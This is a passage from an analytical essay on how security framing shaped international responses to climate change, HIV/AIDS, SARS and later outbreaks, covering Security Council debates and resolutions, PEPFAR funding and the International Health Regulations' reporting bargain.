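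The Paris Agreement of 2015 came out of the UNFCCC, the forum that India and China later defended against the Council. Nearly every government agreed to submit a national plan for its emissions and to try to keep warming well below 2°C. The Council's debates may have helped keep the subject in the news, but it is hard to see what else they contributed. Paris is no great success on emissions, and governments face no penalty for missing their own targets. But it requires each government to say what it will do about the cause of climate change, which the Council has never required.

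The security debate has had some influence on countries' plans under the Paris Agreement. According to the *CSM 2025 progress report* (2026) from the Climate Security Mechanism, a small UN team that works on climate and conflict, the share of these plans that mention peace and security has risen from about a third in earlier rounds. However, mentioning peace and security does not commit a country to cutting emissions.

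The best evidence that security arguments can help comes from energy supply. In *What climate security means now* (2026), a speech at New York Climate Week that September, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Iran war had shown countries the danger of depending on fossil fuel markets. He expected the world to invest $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2026, against $1.2 trillion in fossil fuels. Miliband is an advocate, and falling prices explain some of that investment. But his argument has advantages that the climate argument lacks. Countries face a hostile supplier, can reduce their dependence without waiting for anyone else, and keep the benefit. However, energy security can equally justify drilling at home. McDonald notes that President Obama's case for relying less on foreign oil also helped to justify more drilling in Alaska.

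Research on public opinion is similarly mixed. In the work McDonald cites, security language seems to win over some American sceptics, while Europeans find it less persuasive than arguments about justice or the economy.

### Why terrorism got emergency measures and climate change did not

McDonald compared how the United States, Britain and Australia treated terrorism and climate change in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorism went through every step of the Copenhagen School's sequence. Leaders said that terrorists threatened their countries' survival, and nearly 90 per cent of Americans supported military action in Afghanistan. Governments then fought two wars and expanded surveillance and detention, and the United States created a Department of Homeland Security. The same governments hardly began that sequence for climate change. President Bush's National Security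 Strategy of 2002 mentioned it in passing, and the British and Australian defence papers of 2003 left it out.

McDonald also considers possible emergency measures for climate change, such as a worldwide ban on mining or burning fossil fuels, sanctions or force against heavy emitters, or an institution with the power to enforce climate commitments. No government has come close to any of these. Wæver has remarked that climate change is awkward for his theory, because people have accepted the threat but no emergency measures have followed.

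McDonald accepts several explanations for why governments responded more strongly to terrorism than to climate change. Terrorist attacks are sudden and have an obvious perpetrator, while climate damage is gradual and spread out. The United States believed it could fight terrorists with its existing forces, but no country can stop warming alone. Voters also expected quick benefits from fighting terrorism and distant ones from cutting emissions. But he thinks the most important cause was ideology, which these explanations leave out. Bush and the Australian prime minister, John Howard, rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, as too expensive, and then accepted the enormous cost of invading Iraq.

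McDonald's argument is persuasive about Bush and Howard but less so about their successors. By McDonald's own account, the Biden administration described climate change in 2022 as a potentially existential threat but took no exceptional measures on that scale. It came closest when it used a Cold War law on defence production to support the manufacture of heat pumps and solar parts. When Congress passed the country's largest climate law that year, its sponsors called it the Inflation Reduction Act, presumably because they thought voters cared more about prices. If leaders with opposite beliefs both avoided emergency measures, cost and the need for other countries to act probably matter more than McDonald allows.

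The audience's reluctance to pay for climate action also seems to matter. In a 2019 poll, Australians ranked climate change as a more serious concern than international terrorism, but McDonald notes that their concern tends to fall when a government commits to acting. The lack of an enemy may matter less than Wæver and Deudney thought. McLaren and Corry point out that COVID-19 had no human enemy either, yet governments imposed emergency measures within weeks.

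### When climate policy becomes the threat

McLaren and Corry's main argument is that people can use the language of security against climate action. They draw on "societal security", a concept Wæver and his colleagues developed in the 1990s for cases where a group's identity or way of life is to be protected. Their title echoes a line associated with the first President Bush at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation". If a high-energy way of life must be protected, rapid emission cuts, climate protesters and migrants can all look like threats.

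Some researchers use recent legislation, databases of court cases against protesters, investigative journalism and earlier research on migration to argue that governments have already taken exceptional measures against climate protesters at home and climate migrants at the border. They also expect this way of thinking to favour technologies that promise to deal with warming later, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, because these leave present habits intact.

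Their evidence shows that governments have become harsher, but it is less clear that fear for a way of life is the reason. Protesters who block roads also annoy people who have no opinion about fossil fuels. In 2023 Britain made it a crime for protesters to chain themselves to things in ways that cause serious disruption, but it did so through an ordinary act of Parliament after a long public argument. The result was harsh, but the process looks more like normal politics than emergency rule.

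A clearer example came after they wrote, in January 2025, when President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office. The declaration aimed to speed up the production of fuels including oil, gas and coal, and its definition of energy left out wind and solar power. So an American president did use emergency powers in a dispute over energy and climate, but to produce more fossil fuel.

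### The American reversal, and the position in late 2026

In the 2021 debate the American ambassador told the Council, "The climate crisis is a security crisis". In 2023 the United States was one of eleven members that signed joint pledges to make climate and security a priority of their terms, according to A Plus for Peace, the Swiss government's website for its Council term. Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists nine supporters, and the United States is not among them. The American delegate told the Council that year that the UN should go "back to basics". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had already announced that his department would not work on climate change. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Trump argued against cutting emissions, according to *Competing Climate Visions Clash at UN General Assembly* (Azhar, 2026).

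The reversal shows how little the security label had protected the subject in Washington. American officials had included climate change in defence planning for well over a decade, yet a new administration dropped it within weeks. The policy has lasted better elsewhere. The European Union set out its own approach to climate and security in 2023, and all four EU members then on the Council backed the pledges in 2025. NATO's position is weaker. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, its leaders promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035, and they left climate change out of their declaration.

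The Planetary Security Initiative (2026), a Dutch-backed network, thinks that China increasingly acknowledges climate-related risks, especially when African members raise them, and that the Trump administration is now the bigger obstacle. In 2025, China's delegate suggested that the Council consider climate and security case by case in the conflicts already on its agenda, which is close to what China said in 2021.

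The Council still has no resolution devoted to climate change. After Russia's veto, Krampe and de Coning, researchers at peace institutes in Stockholm and Oslo, expected a delay of "another year or two", but almost five years have passed. They also expected the practical work to continue, and it has. The Environmental Peacebuilding Association's *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* counts eleven UN missions whose work reflects the subject. An informal group of experts from Council members met in 2025 to discuss Afghanistan, Haiti, Libya and other places. More than 80 states belong to a Group of Friends on Climate and Security. But the governments that fund the Climate Security Mechanism warned that resources were tightening as demand rose (German Mission to the UN, 2026).

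Britain has tried hardest to revive the argument. On 12 November 2026 it appointed a Special Representative for Climate Security, Madeleine Alessandri, who had chaired the committee that assesses intelligence for the prime minister. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary speech on climate security at COP31* (2026), Miliband admitted that he saw the security case partly as a way to build "an even wider coalition for climate action". In 1989, Mathews had hoped the word "security" would do much the same. Miliband also said that calling climate change a security issue was not enough, and his figures support this. He told ministers from Chad, Somalia and South Sudan, among others, that countries in the most severe crises receive $2 per person in climate finance, compared with $162 in countries not in crisis.

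## How the security case for HIV/AIDS won attention, and how it lost support

The Security Council first debated HIV/AIDS in 2000, seven years before it first debated climate change, and adopted a resolution on the disease just over six months later. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, usually takes about ten years to make an untreated person seriously ill, and by 2000 doctors had known about AIDS for almost twenty years. The epidemic was therefore more like climate change than a sudden outbreak. People who wanted governments to treat it as a security threat had to persuade officials in Washington, then the members of the Security Council, and then the many governments and agencies that would have to pay for a response.

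### Early warnings in Washington

In 1991 American intelligence analysts forecast that 45 million people would have caught HIV by 2000. The Washington Post reported in 2000 that officials had mostly ignored their memorandum, though the forecast turned out to be too low. In 1992 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published a report on emerging infections. *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System* (Rushton, 2009) lists that report among the earliest prominent claims that HIV threatened American national security.

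The US government released another intelligence estimate on infectious diseases in 2000. Feldbaum, Lee and Patel (2006), in *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS*, explain that its analysts counted a disease as a threat if it could endanger Americans, weaken US forces abroad, or unsettle countries where the United States had significant interests. That test has little to do with how many people die. Noncommunicable diseases caused comparable illness and death worldwide, but the analysts did not treat them as security threats.

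AIDS campaigners had an obvious reason to present the disease as a security threat. The political scientist Dennis Altman, whom Rushton quotes, observed that calling AIDS a health issue leaves it to a single ministry, often a weak one, while calling it a security issue moves it far up a government's agenda. In the spring of 2000 the Clinton administration designated AIDS a threat to US national security, but Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, said publicly that he did not see it as one. Americans were still divided over the argument while Clinton's officials were making it at the United Nations.

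### How the Council came to talk about peacekeepers

Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, put AIDS on the Security Council's agenda and persuaded Vice-President Al Gore to preside over the first debate, on 10 January 2000. More than 40 people spoke over seven hours, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS* (2000). Gore told the members that in more than 4,000 meetings they had never discussed a health issue as a security threat (UN Security Council, *4087th Meeting*, 2000). He called AIDS "a global aggressor that must be defeated", which cast it as the kind of enemy that Deudney thought environmental problems lacked. His speech had two referent objects, people's lives and the state. He said that security was at heart about protecting lives, and that AIDS also threatened the institutions that defend a society, including its army.

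Kofi Annan, the secretary-general, said AIDS had killed about ten times as many people in Africa in 1999 as armed conflict had. He thought the loss of teachers, health workers and parents in unstable societies was "a sure recipe for more conflict". Gore predicted that AIDS deaths between 2000 and 2010 would rival the deaths in all the wars of the twentieth century. His prediction was far too high. In 2011 the Council put the toll over the epidemic's first thirty years at more than 25 million, and the Second World War alone killed at least twice as many.

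Several members doubted that HIV/AIDS was the Security Council's business. Rushton, who obtained British diplomatic telegrams under the Freedom of Information Act, found that the opposition had been mostly private. The Russian and Chinese representatives did not speak in the January debate. France opposed the idea at first, and so, apparently, did many of the largest troop contributors to UN missions. Britain backed the Americans in public, but four days before the vote the Foreign Office told its diplomats that the text "does not obviously fall within the Security Council's competence". It told them to keep supporting the text while trying to shorten it.

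Focusing on peacekeepers made the Council's involvement easier to defend. The Council sends peacekeeping missions, so it was hard to argue that the health of their soldiers was another UN body's responsibility. The narrow focus also limited the authority the Council could claim. If it had found that an epidemic threatened international peace, it could in principle have given states orders about it, which is the kind of authority that Russia, India and China refused it over climate in 2021. Holbrooke could also make a concrete case about peacekeepers, arguing that it was a cruel irony to send soldiers to end a war and have them spread HIV.

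The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308* on 17 July 2000. Its most quoted phrase, that the pandemic "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", is in the preamble. The numbered paragraphs, which set out what the Council wanted done, are almost entirely about the training, testing and treatment of peacekeepers. The Council addressed its one request for action to the secretary-general and only "encouraged" governments. Two days before the vote, the draft still contained a decision to keep the matter under review, but negotiators replaced it with an expression of "keen interest" in further discussion. Rushton quotes Michael Wood, a former Foreign Office lawyer, who described preambles as "a dumping ground" for proposals that members will not accept in the numbered paragraphs.

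Rushton therefore doubts that the Council ever accepted the security claim. He notes that the United States pressed hard, and that a permanent member would have looked very bad vetoing a resolution on a disease that was killing millions. The members probably accepted that HIV was a problem for peacekeeping, but not that an epidemic as such was a threat to peace.

The resolution worked within those limits. By 2009, according to Rushton, most large missions had a full-time AIDS adviser, and peacekeepers received AIDS training before they left home, along with condoms and free, voluntary testing. None of this was an exceptional measure in the Copenhagen School's sense, and the Council raised no large sums for the wider epidemic.

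### Armies, states and wars

The wider security case depended on three factual claims: that HIV was crippling armies, that it would make states collapse, and that war spread the virus. Peter Piot, who led UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on the disease, had promoted the security argument from the start, and UNAIDS commissioned a review to give the Council better evidence. In *HIV/AIDS and security*, Tony Barnett and Prins (2006) summarized their findings from the year before, that the evidence was strikingly "patchy" and people had read too much into it. In their report to UNAIDS, they complained that writers copied alarming infection rates from one another until weakly supported opinions were treated as facts.

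The claim about armies shows how this could happen. In 1998 UNAIDS estimated that sexually transmitted diseases were generally two to five times as common among soldiers as among civilians. By 2006, newer estimates put HIV rates in armies at or slightly above those of civilians in the same country, Feldbaum and colleagues reported. Some analysts had also counted every infected soldier as lost, but because the illness takes years to develop, many conscripts finish their service before they have symptoms.

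The security case was based on a real problem. Feldbaum and colleagues cite a report that AIDS caused more than half of deaths in service in some African armies and police forces. They also cite unpublished figures in which the infection rate among Nigerian peacekeepers in Sierra Leone rose from 7% to 10% to 15% over three years of duty. But many governments kept such data secret, so nobody could say how typical these cases were.

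The evidence that AIDS would bring down states was weaker. Feldbaum and colleagues found no evidence linking the disease directly to instability, even though life expectancy had fallen below 40 in nine African countries. Some analysts had feared that orphans would become criminals or recruits for extremists, but relatives were caring for most of them. Botswana had one of the highest infection rates in the world and remained one of Africa's most stable democracies.

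Nicholas Eberstadt, an American demographer, made a related forecast for Russia, India and China, all of which have nuclear weapons. He estimated that intermediate to severe epidemics there could cause 193 to 259 million new infections by 2025. UNAIDS now estimates that about 91 million people worldwide had caught HIV by the end of 2024.

The third claim was that war spreads HIV. In 2007, Paul Spiegel, an epidemiologist at the UN refugee agency, and his colleagues reviewed surveys from seven African countries and did not find enough data to show that conflict had raised infection rates. Refugees mostly had lower rates than the people living around their camps. The claim had seemed the most plausible because war brings rape, displacement and the collapse of clinics, but war can also cut people off from trade and travel, which slows the spread of the virus.

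The largest attempt to settle these questions was the AIDS, Security and Conflict Initiative (ASCI), a three-year programme that drew on 29 studies and had partners in 17 countries, according to UNAIDS's *AIDS and security* (2009). Its final report, *HIV/AIDS, Security and Conflict* (2009), by de Waal, Klot and colleagues, concluded that the evidence did not support several of the more alarming claimed links between HIV and the security of states. The researchers could hardly identify any causal effect at national level, because the epidemic develops slowly and state weakness and disease affect each other in many ways. There may still have been an effect, and they thought that the usual measures of state fragility missed damage to local government and communities.

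The ASCI researchers still supported part of the security case. They found that HIV could harm an army's morale, cohesion and fighting ability, mainly in individual units, and that infection depended partly on what commanders did. They also shifted attention from war to its aftermath, when soldiers go home, refugees return, and health services cannot cope.

By then the Council had mostly lost interest. It had met on the subject in 2001, 2003 and 2005, but it held no meeting in 2007, and when heads of state addressed it that September on peace and security in Africa, nobody mentioned AIDS. Rushton reports that the review for UNAIDS contributed directly to this, though his source is a remark by a colleague. He accepts that members may instead have thought the work on peacekeepers was finished. In either case, the campaigners had tied their cause to claims that researchers could check. AIDS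 was killing around two million people a year while scholars argued over infection rates among soldiers, and those deaths were reason enough to act without any argument about armies. A security case for AI risk could run into the same difficulty if it rests on forecasts more specific than the evidence allows.

### Where the money came from

Spending on AIDS in low- and middle-income countries rose from under $900 million in 1999 to about $16 billion in 2009. The number of people receiving treatment there rose from about 400,000 at the end of 2003 to 5.2 million at the end of 2009. Feldbaum and colleagues credit the security argument with bringing attention to AIDS at the highest levels of international politics and increasing funding.

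The timing only modestly supports that claim. At the Council, Gore promised that the administration would ask Congress for another $150 million, which would bring American spending on AIDS abroad to $325 million, according to California Healthline's *GORE: Proclaims AIDS a Global Security Threat*. The very large sums came three years later, when President George W. Bush proposed the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), worth $15 billion over five years. Although Bush also talked about threats in that speech, setting out his case against Iraq, he presented PEPFAR as "a work of mercy".

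Others had been making that kind of argument to Congress. In 2002 Jesse Helms, a conservative senator who had long opposed foreign aid, came to support spending on AIDS in Africa after appeals from the singer Bono and the evangelist Franklin Graham. The security argument did matter in Bush's government. After the attacks of September 2001, his National Security Strategy called failing states a greater danger to America than conquering ones, and Feldbaum and colleagues think this drew attention to African countries that Western security officials had ignored. Rushton also accepts that PEPFAR was partly a response to security concerns.

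PEPFAR's choice of countries is better evidence of its motives than the speeches, and it did not closely follow either strategic importance or medical need. The fifteen original focus countries included Nigeria and Ethiopia, whose armies the intelligence analysts had worried about, but also Botswana, Zambia and Guyana, which mattered much less to American strategists. Russia, India and China were left out. So were Malawi, Lesotho and Swaziland, though all three had very high infection rates.

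Outside the United States, the security argument seems to have mattered less. The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, grew out of a 2001 special session of the UN General Assembly, where Rushton was struck by how little anyone talked about security. The Millennium Development Goals, which governments drew up after a UN summit in September 2000, treated AIDS as a poverty and health issue. Even before Resolution 1308, Annan had called on governments to cut infection rates among young people by a quarter by 2010. But Gore's debate came before all of this and may have made it easier.

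About half of the $16 billion came from the affected countries themselves, which had reason to act without the American security argument because their citizens were dying. Competition from Indian manufacturers also cut the price of a year's drug treatment from more than $10,000 per person in 2000 to a few hundred dollars, and eventually to less. Without that fall in price, $16 billion would have treated far fewer people. The security argument probably helped bring AIDS to the attention of heads of government in 2000, but most of the money and treatment had other causes.

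### Elbe's dilemma

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe granted that calling the disease a security threat could raise awareness and money. But he thought it would shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. He also expected governments to think in terms of threat and defence. Aid would then depend on narrow national interest rather than altruism, and states could give their elites and soldiers priority in AIDS funding because these people maintain security. Describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would undo years of work to make HIV seem like an ordinary medical condition.

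The first danger largely did not materialise. PEPFAR worked through American civilian agencies, charities and churches, and affected communities have a vote on the Global Fund's board. The clearest interference in PEPFAR came from domestic moral politics. Congress at first reserved a third of PEPFAR's prevention money for programmes that promoted abstinence until marriage, and required groups that received PEPFAR funding to oppose prostitution.

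There is some evidence that soldiers were given priority. Resolution 1308 was about them, and in 2009 the ASCI researchers still saw a need to recommend that armies align their AIDS programmes with civilian ones, so that both shared the burden fairly. But more than five million people were in treatment, so soldiers can only have been a small minority of those who benefited.

Elbe's concern about stigma has the most dramatic cases behind it, but their dates fit his argument poorly. In 1987 the United States barred foreigners with HIV from entering, under an amendment by Jesse Helms, and Congress wrote the ban into immigration law in 1993. After a coup in Haiti in 1991, American forces intercepted refugees at sea and took them to Guantánamo Bay. More than 200 who had plausible asylum claims tested positive for HIV and were held there in a fenced camp, some for over a year, until a federal judge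 ordered their release in June 1993.

All of this happened well before Gore spoke of an aggressor, so the campaign of 2000 cannot have caused it. The government relied on public health and immigration law and did not need to declare a security threat, which fits Balzacq's point that officials can treat people as a danger through practices alone. Congress removed the ban from the law in 2008, in the same act that renewed PEPFAR, and the last regulation ended in January 2010. The most notorious American restriction therefore ended during the years when the security argument was supposedly making matters worse.

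Two smaller cases fit Elbe's argument better. In 2001, the year after the Council linked peacekeepers with HIV, Eritrea demanded that it keep infected soldiers out of the UN mission on the border with Ethiopia. The Council refused. Russia has rejected recruits with HIV since 2003, according to Feldbaum and colleagues, even though a shortage of healthy conscripts gave it reason to accept them. Neither government necessarily got the idea from the Council. The Council had asked for voluntary and confidential testing, which gives infected soldiers some protection.

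Elbe never rejected the label outright. In *AIDS, a Global Stake of Security*, published in the French journal *Politique étrangère*, he argued that scholars and governments had to acknowledge the security side of AIDS if the response was to match the size of the problem. His 2006 article ended with the hope that people who knew the dangers of linking AIDS to security could do so in ways that reduced them. By 2011 he was arguing that public health also influenced security, because doctors and public health officials gained a larger role in security policy as governments came to see diseases as threats. That view is milder than his fear of soldiers taking over from civil society, and the record of the 2000s mostly supports it.

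### A more modest resolution in 2011

The Council returned to AIDS on 7 June 2011, a month before its second debate on climate change. Under Gabon's presidency, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1983. The United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting 1983 (2011), Security Council Encourages Inclusion of HIV Prevention* (2011) describes the Council as reaffirming that AIDS threatened international peace and security. The resolution's wording is more careful. It calls HIV a formidable challenge to "the development, progress and stability of societies" and does not repeat the warning from 2000 about an unchecked pandemic.

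Michel Sidibé, who had succeeded Piot at UNAIDS, told the Council that the risk to peace and security was "far more nuanced than we thought in 2000", though he still thought Holbrooke had been right to raise it. The new resolution reflected much of what researchers had learned since then. It covered sexual violence, the needs of women and girls, and the period after a war when fighters give up their weapons. It also asked peacekeepers to include HIV prevention in their work with local people, whereas the 2000 resolution had mostly concerned peacekeepers' own health. Ban Ki-moon, the secretary-general, said that some 14,000 peacekeepers had received testing or counselling. Russia supported the text, but its representative said the Council should keep to missions and post-conflict situations, much the same limit that had made agreement possible eleven years before.

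### PEPFAR since 2025

PEPFAR outlasted the security argument by many years. Both parties renewed it repeatedly, and American officials credit it with saving about 25 million lives. On 20 January 2025, President Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days, and clinics in several African countries closed or sent staff home. The State Department soon issued a waiver for life-saving treatment, but it covered little prevention, and many organizations could not get paid. The administration then dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had run a large part of the programme. PEPFAR's main legal authorization lapsed in March 2025, though Congress can still fund it year to year.

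Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that every dollar of aid had to make America safer, stronger or more prosperous. This is close to the national-interest test that Elbe feared, although it came from a government sceptical of aid in general, not from Holbrooke's campaign. In September 2025 the State Department applied the test to health. In its new strategy, it promised to stop outbreaks before they reached the United States, to keep paying for HIV drugs and front-line health workers for the time being, and to hand the costs to the recipient countries. Preventing outbreaks is a weak reason to fund HIV programmes, because HIV has been in the United States for decades and causes no sudden emergency there.

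Congress supported PEPFAR more strongly than the White House did. In July 2025 senators removed a $400 million cut to the programme from a package of spending cancellations, and early in 2026 Congress provided a little under $6 billion for HIV abroad, including the American share of the Global Fund. Other donors were also cutting back. The Global Fund had asked for $18 billion for its next three years but had pledges of $11.3 billion by the end of its pledging summit in November 2025.

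UNAIDS counted 31.6 million people in treatment at the end of 2024. In July 2025 it estimated that if the services the United States had supported collapsed completely, there would be an extra six million infections and four million deaths by 2029. The administration has instead been negotiating agreements under which governments take on more of the cost. Kenya signed the first in December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya agreed to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Within days, a Kenyan court suspended the part of the deal that covered sharing patients' data.

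## How outbreak alarms turn into travel bans: SARS and after

HIV had been spreading for decades before the Security Council discussed it, but governments had only weeks to react to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus. The first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in China's southern Guangdong province, and by the following summer the disease had reached about 30 countries.

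Foreign observers noticed something early but misread it. Heymann and Rodier (2004), who both worked at the World Health Organization (WHO), report in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* that a Canadian system that scans news reports picked up an influenza outbreak in China in late November. WHO asked Beijing about it twice, and on 12 December Beijing replied that 22 of 23 virus samples were an ordinary type of influenza. The reply was probably accurate, because influenza and SARS seem to have been spreading in Guangdong at the same time.

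Guangdong's officials did not tell the central government about the new disease until 8 February 2003, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. Two days later, WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infection said to have killed more than 100 people. The health ministry then reported 300 cases and 5 deaths and said the outbreak was coming under control. For a time, China obstructed WHO teams that wanted to investigate.

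*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* attributes the reporting delay to fear of the political and economic consequences. *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics* adds that China had no effective national surveillance system, and that medical examiners who found chlamydia in several of the dead wrongly took it for the cause. A duty to report can discourage concealment, but it doesn't help when doctors haven't yet identified the disease.

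### Alerts that WHO had no clear authority to issue

WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003 and a second on 15 March, when it knew of more than 150 suspected new cases in places including Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. It first asked travellers only to be watchful, then asked airports to screen passengers, and from April advised people to stay away from areas where health workers could not trace how each patient had caught SARS.

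Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014) point out in *WHO decides on the exception?* that no government had given WHO the power to issue its SARS travel warnings. The rules then in force covered a few listed diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO could make recommendations only after the affected state had reported an outbreak. WHO also broke with its usual practice by publicly criticizing a member, China, for withholding information.

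In the Copenhagen School's terms, WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, made a securitizing move when she called SARS a "worldwide health threat". She could not close a border or quarantine anyone, so the move depended on travellers, airlines and governments believing her, and they largely did. When WHO advised against non-essential travel to Toronto in April, Canadian officials protested, and WHO withdrew the advice within a week or so. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen note that the affected governments objected in public while working to meet WHO's criteria.

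Governments imposed the coercive measures. Taiwan quarantined more than 130,000 people and Toronto more than 20,000, mostly in their homes, and Singapore put cameras in some homes to check that people stayed there. Very few of those quarantined had SARS. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* credits early isolation of patients, contact tracing, quarantine and infection control in hospitals with ending the epidemic. Isolating the sick probably contributed most, since people with SARS were most infectious several days after they fell ill.

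WHO declared the SARS outbreak contained on 5 July 2003. WHO's final count was 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, though other published death totals are as high as 916.

### The bargain in the 2005 rules

WHO's member states asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations (IHR) in the mid-1990s, but the talks stalled because nobody could specify in advance which unknown diseases should count. SARS ended the deadlock. In May 2003 health ministers from 192 countries endorsed the way WHO had gathered information on the outbreak, and two years later they adopted the revised IHR, which took effect in June 2007. This is good evidence that alarm can produce cooperation, but here it sped up an existing plan, since WHO staff had proposed the central idea of the new rules by 2002.

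The Regulations bind every member state that does not opt out. In outline, they work like this:

1. A government that finds an unusual outbreak answers four questions about it: whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. If two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.
2. WHO may also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. It asks the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the state turns down WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows.
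3. The director-general decides whether the outbreak is a *public health emergency of international concern*, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A committee of experts advises, and the affected state can argue its case but has no veto.
4. The director-general then recommends measures, including on travel. These recommendations are advice, and they lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.
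5. Other states may go further than WHO advises. But they must have scientific grounds, and they may not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives would. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or holds them up for more than a day, must tell WHO why within 48 hours.

A government that reports early gives up the chance to deal with an outbreak quietly, and in return other governments promise not to overreact. The duties to report and verify are a direct response to what China did in 2003. The promise not to overreact is much weaker, because WHO can ask a state to reconsider a travel ban but cannot order it to, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides have agreed to that.

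### Who closed their borders

The first serious test of that promise was the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014. WHO advised against general travel bans. For *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) searched government, travel and news websites and wrote to embassies. They found usable information on 187 of the 196 states bound by the Regulations, of which 58 (31 per cent) had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Forty-three refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in the affected countries, and the other 15 imposed conditions such as quarantine or a medical certificate.

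Wealth explains little of this. Australia and Canada banned entry, but so did 18 African states, and only one country in WHO's European region did. The Regulations allow measures stricter than the advice if they have good grounds, but some of these measures did not. Afghanistan demanded a certificate that the traveller was free of Ebola, although symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus until the third day of illness. The survey dates from March and April 2015, so it would have missed bans that governments had already lifted.

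On 30 January 2020, WHO again declared an emergency and again recommended no travel restrictions. *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) covers 11,431 travel measures from that year. More than 60 per cent of WHO's 194 members had adopted one before the declaration, and about two-thirds of those had gone beyond health checks on travellers. By 18 March every member had at least one measure. Six had closed their borders completely before WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, and about 56 per cent had done so by the end of the year. For the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, Grépin and colleagues put the share of countries with travel measures at only a quarter to a third, though the Ebola figure leaves out the many states that only screened arrivals.

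Low-income members were the most likely to close their borders completely. Almost 80 per cent did so, compared with about 40 per cent of high-income members, perhaps because poorer countries could not test enough travellers to use more selective measures.

WHO's alarm may have contributed to governments' travel measures. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that these measures followed the pandemic announcement even after allowing for media attention and the number of cases. This doesn't prove that the announcement caused them, but it suggests that governments responded to the warning and ignored the advice that came with it.

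Governments were not always wrong to restrict travel. When COVID-19 began, many experts thought border measures were useless, but Grépin and colleagues report that the evidence now supports some of them, especially quarantine combined with testing, if governments apply them early and to all arrivals. That makes the bargain harder to keep. WHO could more easily persuade governments to stop closing borders if doing so never helped, but a careful government may sometimes close its border for good reasons and still punish the country that gave the warning.

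### The penalty on honest reporting

If a health minister reports twenty cases of an unfamiliar fever, her country may lose its tourists and some of its exports within days. If she waits, the outbreak may die out without any economic loss. An early report mostly benefits people in other countries. Waiting becomes more tempting each time other governments break their promise to limit travel and trade restrictions. Any scheme for reporting AI incidents could face the same problem.

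The case health officials cite most often is Omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa found it in samples from November 2021 and quickly shared its genetic sequence. South Africa notified WHO on 24 November. Britain was the first country to ban flights from the region, according to *Omicron*, and the United States restricted entry on 26 November. *The End of the Beginning?* describes severe costs for southern African economies, especially in tourism. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants.

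The bans achieved little. *Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant* reports that the first American patient had flown home from South Africa on 22 November, two days before South Africa notified WHO. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already dominant there. Britain also had far more COVID-19 than the countries it was shutting out. *Has Omicron Changed the Evolution of the Pandemic?* puts Britain's rate on 11 November at about 50 new cases a day per 100,000 people, compared with 0.17 in sub-Saharan Africa. Limited testing in Africa explains part of that gap but can hardly explain all of it.

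There is less evidence that such bans make the next country delay reporting an outbreak. South Africa reported Omicron promptly even though other countries had banned its travellers over an earlier variant the previous winter. Governments that hide outbreaks rarely explain why, so researchers can seldom observe the effect. The best evidence is older. *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* summarizes a talk in which David Heymann said that some countries did not report infections under the pre-2005 rules, in part to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies. China's conduct in 2003 is also consistent with this explanation.

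After SARS, China built an online system for hospitals to report suspected cases directly to national authorities. Yet in early 2020, China's slow reporting from Wuhan again led other governments to suspect that it was playing down an outbreak. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* concludes that the old exchange of early warning for open borders had been "broken yet again". China had been slow to warn, other governments had restricted travel, and each side could blame the other.

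### How high the bar should be

One response to these costs is to treat fewer diseases as security threats. In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark (2008) set out the case for using the label rarely. It may lead governments to suspend ordinary rights, and overusing the word "security" would weaken it, as Wæver and Deudney also argued. Governments might then apply the label only to pathogens that spread fast.

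The objection is that this would exclude HIV/AIDS, which spreads slowly and has killed far more people than SARS or Ebola. If governments in badly affected countries viewed AIDS as a security threat, they might see a self-interested reason to spend more on it. Selgelid and Enemark conclude that the answer depends partly on facts and partly on what "security" means, and they distinguish how serious a threat is from what measures it requires.

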